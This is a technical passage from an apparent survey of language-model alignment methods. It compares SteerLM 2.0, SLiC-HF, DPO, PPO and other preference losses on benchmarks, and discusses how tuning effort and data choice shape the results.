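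A policy trained this way may not produce answers that earn the scores in its prompt, so the NVIDIA team added a second stage, SteerLM 2.0. Its target comes from the same application of Bayes' rule as the feedback-conditional policy's. If $a$ is the requested set of scores, an answer's target probability is proportional to $P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)$. The current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ writes ten answers to each prompt, and training adjusts the log-likelihood of each answer $y_i$ with the weight

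$$\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} - \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}, \qquad w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x, a)}, \qquad b_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x, a)}$$

An answer becomes more likely if the target gives it more probability than the policy does. In the three-answer example from the opening section, suppose the policy starts equal to the reference model and writes A, B and C once each. If $P(a \mid x, y)$ is the judge's chance of approval, the target shares are 0.125, 0.313 and 0.563, while the policy's share is a third for each. The weights are the differences between these shares: −0.21 for A, −0.02 for B and +0.23 for C. This is very close to what RLOO does with a group of samples, so SteerLM 2.0 is no longer purely supervised learning.

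NVIDIA trained Llama 3 70B with each method. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. TruthfulQA tests whether a model picks true answers over common misconceptions.

| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 60.3 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 63.2 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, second round on its own answers | 8.09 | 63.3 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
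| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 59.2 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 leads only on MT-Bench, which the researchers also used to choose checkpoints. On Arena-Hard, the margins of error are about ±2 points, so the methods are hard to tell apart. The clearest difference is on TruthfulQA, where DPO improved on SFT and PPO made the model worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO's training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions.

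PPO was carefully tuned over five learning rates and five KL penalties, but it trained for only 64 steps of 128 answers each, or about 8,000 answers. SteerLM 2.0 and the second round of DPO each used 200,000 answers per round. The result shows that conditioning on scores can compete with a short PPO run, though the developers of the conditioning method ran the test themselves. An earlier comparison in *HelpSteer* (2023) was less even because the RLHF baseline trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, while SteerLM trained on Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection.

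### SLiC-HF against other offline losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained SLiC on existing preference pairs, using the same learning rate as for DPO. Meng and colleagues tested SLiC-HF more fairly, searching four learning rates for every method, along with four values each for SLiC-HF's margin and the weight of its SFT term. They tried only three values of β for DPO.

The comparison used two kinds of set-up, each with a Mistral 7B and a Llama 3 8B model. In the "base" set-ups, a pretrained model was fine-tuned on public conversations and then trained on the UltraFeedback preference pairs. In the "instruct" set-ups, training started from a released chat model. That model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a ranking model chose the best and worst as a pair. This is close to SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank variant, but it yields one pair per prompt instead of seven.

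The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with its own.

| Method | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
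| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SLiC-HF improved every starting model but scored below DPO each time, by 2.7 to 13.4 points. The gap was largest for the Llama 3 chat model, where training on ranked samples from the model itself added less than a point with SLiC-HF and 14 points with DPO. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored higher in three set-ups, but SLiC-HF scored higher with the Mistral chat model, 18.9 to 16.3. The two scored about the same on MT-Bench, but Meng and colleagues found that this test, which has only 80 questions, does not distinguish well between methods.

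SLiC-HF's low win rates are more likely due to its lack of a reference model or length adjustment than to its hinge loss. CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) also compares raw likelihoods and adds an SFT term, but it uses DPO's logistic curve instead of a hinge, and its win rates were within 2 points of SLiC-HF's. When Meng and colleagues removed the length adjustment from SimPO, its win rate with the Mistral base model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, close to SLiC-HF's. RRHF also adjusts for length but did little better than SLiC-HF in most set-ups, so length adjustment alone isn't enough to produce a high win rate.

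Meng and colleagues did not include PPO in their comparison, so the only direct comparison of SLiC-HF with PPO is still the one by SLiC-HF's developers. Nobody appears to have trained one model with the original SLiC-HF loss and another with a well-tuned online method, using the same starting point and the same source of judgements for both.

### Eight losses with the same tuning

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a neutral test of offline losses, since they weren't proposing a new method. They compared eight losses using the same starting model and data, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. The first results column shows how often GPT-4o preferred a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries of Reddit posts to the reference summaries. The second shows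 Arena-Hard scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback.

| Loss | Type | Reddit summaries | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | 35.6 | 2.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
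| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On summaries, seven of the eight losses finished within 2.4 points of one another. On Arena-Hard, all four pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores, beat all four pointwise losses, which push each answer's score up or down separately. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, this one gave the largest difference. A Mistral 7B model showed the same split, but results for the 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback were mixed.

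Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity by pushing scores further apart on pairs it already ranks correctly. They expect this to matter only for tasks of moderate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and can't learn the difficult pairs in very hard tasks with either a pointwise or a pairwise loss.

The advantages that inventors had reported also shrank or reversed when all the methods were tuned equally. In Meng and colleagues' experiments with the Llama 3 base model, SimPO led DPO by 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. In this comparison it led by only 2.5 points, and the margins of error overlapped. Cal-DPO beat DPO in its inventors' tests but scored almost 4 points lower than DPO here. The base models and training details differed between studies, so tuning may not explain all of the change.

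The eight losses do not include SLiC. Its hinge loss is pairwise, which is encouraging, but CPO's loss is also pairwise, and CPO performed poorly in Meng and colleagues' tests.

One experiment bears on SLiC-HF's SFT term. ORPO normally combines an SFT loss with a loss on the odds of the two answers. Starting from a model that had already gone through SFT, ORPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 13.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with the SFT loss and 24.1% without it. Song and colleagues found the opposite for PRO, whose word overlap with the reference answers fell from 21.5 to 9.9 when they removed the SFT term, probably because PRO trains in a single stage and the term has to replace a separate SFT stage. SLiC-HF starts from an SFT model, like ORPO in the first experiment, but its SFT term usually had a freely tunable weight.

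### PPO against DPO

Among the main methods, outside researchers have repeatedly compared only PPO and DPO, and the results depend heavily on how well each group runs PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues found PPO far behind DPO on dialogue, but Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found PPO ahead in all their experiments on dialogue and programming.

Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's poor reputation to missing implementation details. The changes that helped most were normalising the advantages, using large batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. The benefit of a moving reference may not be specific to PPO, since it also improved results with the online direct losses in the BPO experiments.

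"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" proves that every PPO solution also minimises DPO's loss, but that some policies minimise DPO's loss without being PPO solutions. These policies can favour answers that the preference data do not cover. Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only preference pair ranks the first answer above the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has probability zero, so a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises it as well as one that always gives the first answer. PPO can't produce the 0.1, 0, 0.9 policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives.

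The example is extreme because real language models give almost every answer some probability. But in a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers unlikely. On a real safety dataset, DPO improved when Xu and colleagues reduced the mismatch between the training answers and the model's own. This supports the earlier finding that much of PPO's advantage comes from the source of the answers.

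The best-known result is on CodeContests, a collection of competition programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of the problems when it could generate 1,000 attempts at each and submit ten, compared with 16.4% for DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. The two systems differ in much more than their training algorithm, so the result shows that PPO can work well on programming but doesn't measure its advantage over DPO.

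More recent studies often compare other methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) compares PPO with DPO, KTO and ORPO. GRPO has replaced PPO as the online baseline in tests of the newer feedback methods, but the methods' inventors ran most of these tests. Kim and colleagues independently tested SDPO on mathematics, and their results favoured GRPO.

### How much depends on the data

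The choice of data can matter more than the algorithm. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, SFT on Open Assistant gave Llama 3 70B an Arena-Hard score of 9.8, while SFT on a larger collection written mostly by other language models gave 39.6. All the preference methods they then applied to the second model produced scores between about 39 and 43.

The benefit of conditioning on scores also depended on the data. Adding SteerLM's scores to the Open Assistant data raised the Arena-Hard score from 9.8 to 19.2, but adding them to the better data left it almost unchanged. Open Assistant's answers vary widely in quality, so the scores help the model learn which ones to imitate. When nearly all the answers are good, the scores add little information. This may be why hindsight methods look better in some studies than in others. However, the scores came from a reward model trained on additional human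 ratings, which ordinary SFT did not use.

Preference pairs also differ in how much they help training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured each pair's influence by how closely its training step matches the step that would most improve results on a separate validation set. They divided the pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO training on each. The least influential third made the model worse at ranking new pairs. The most influential third helped at first but led to overfitting, and the middle third gave the steadiest improvement.

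Calculating influence exactly for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two approximate scores that took five minutes. Training on the 50 to 64% of pairs that these scores selected raised win rates by an average of 13.58% over training on all the data. The average covers several model families and both DPO and SLiC. It may be too high, because it comes from the group that proposed the selection rule.

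They also found that a pair that helps one model can harm another. A comparison that uses only one model and one dataset may therefore favour one method, even if every method gets the same data.
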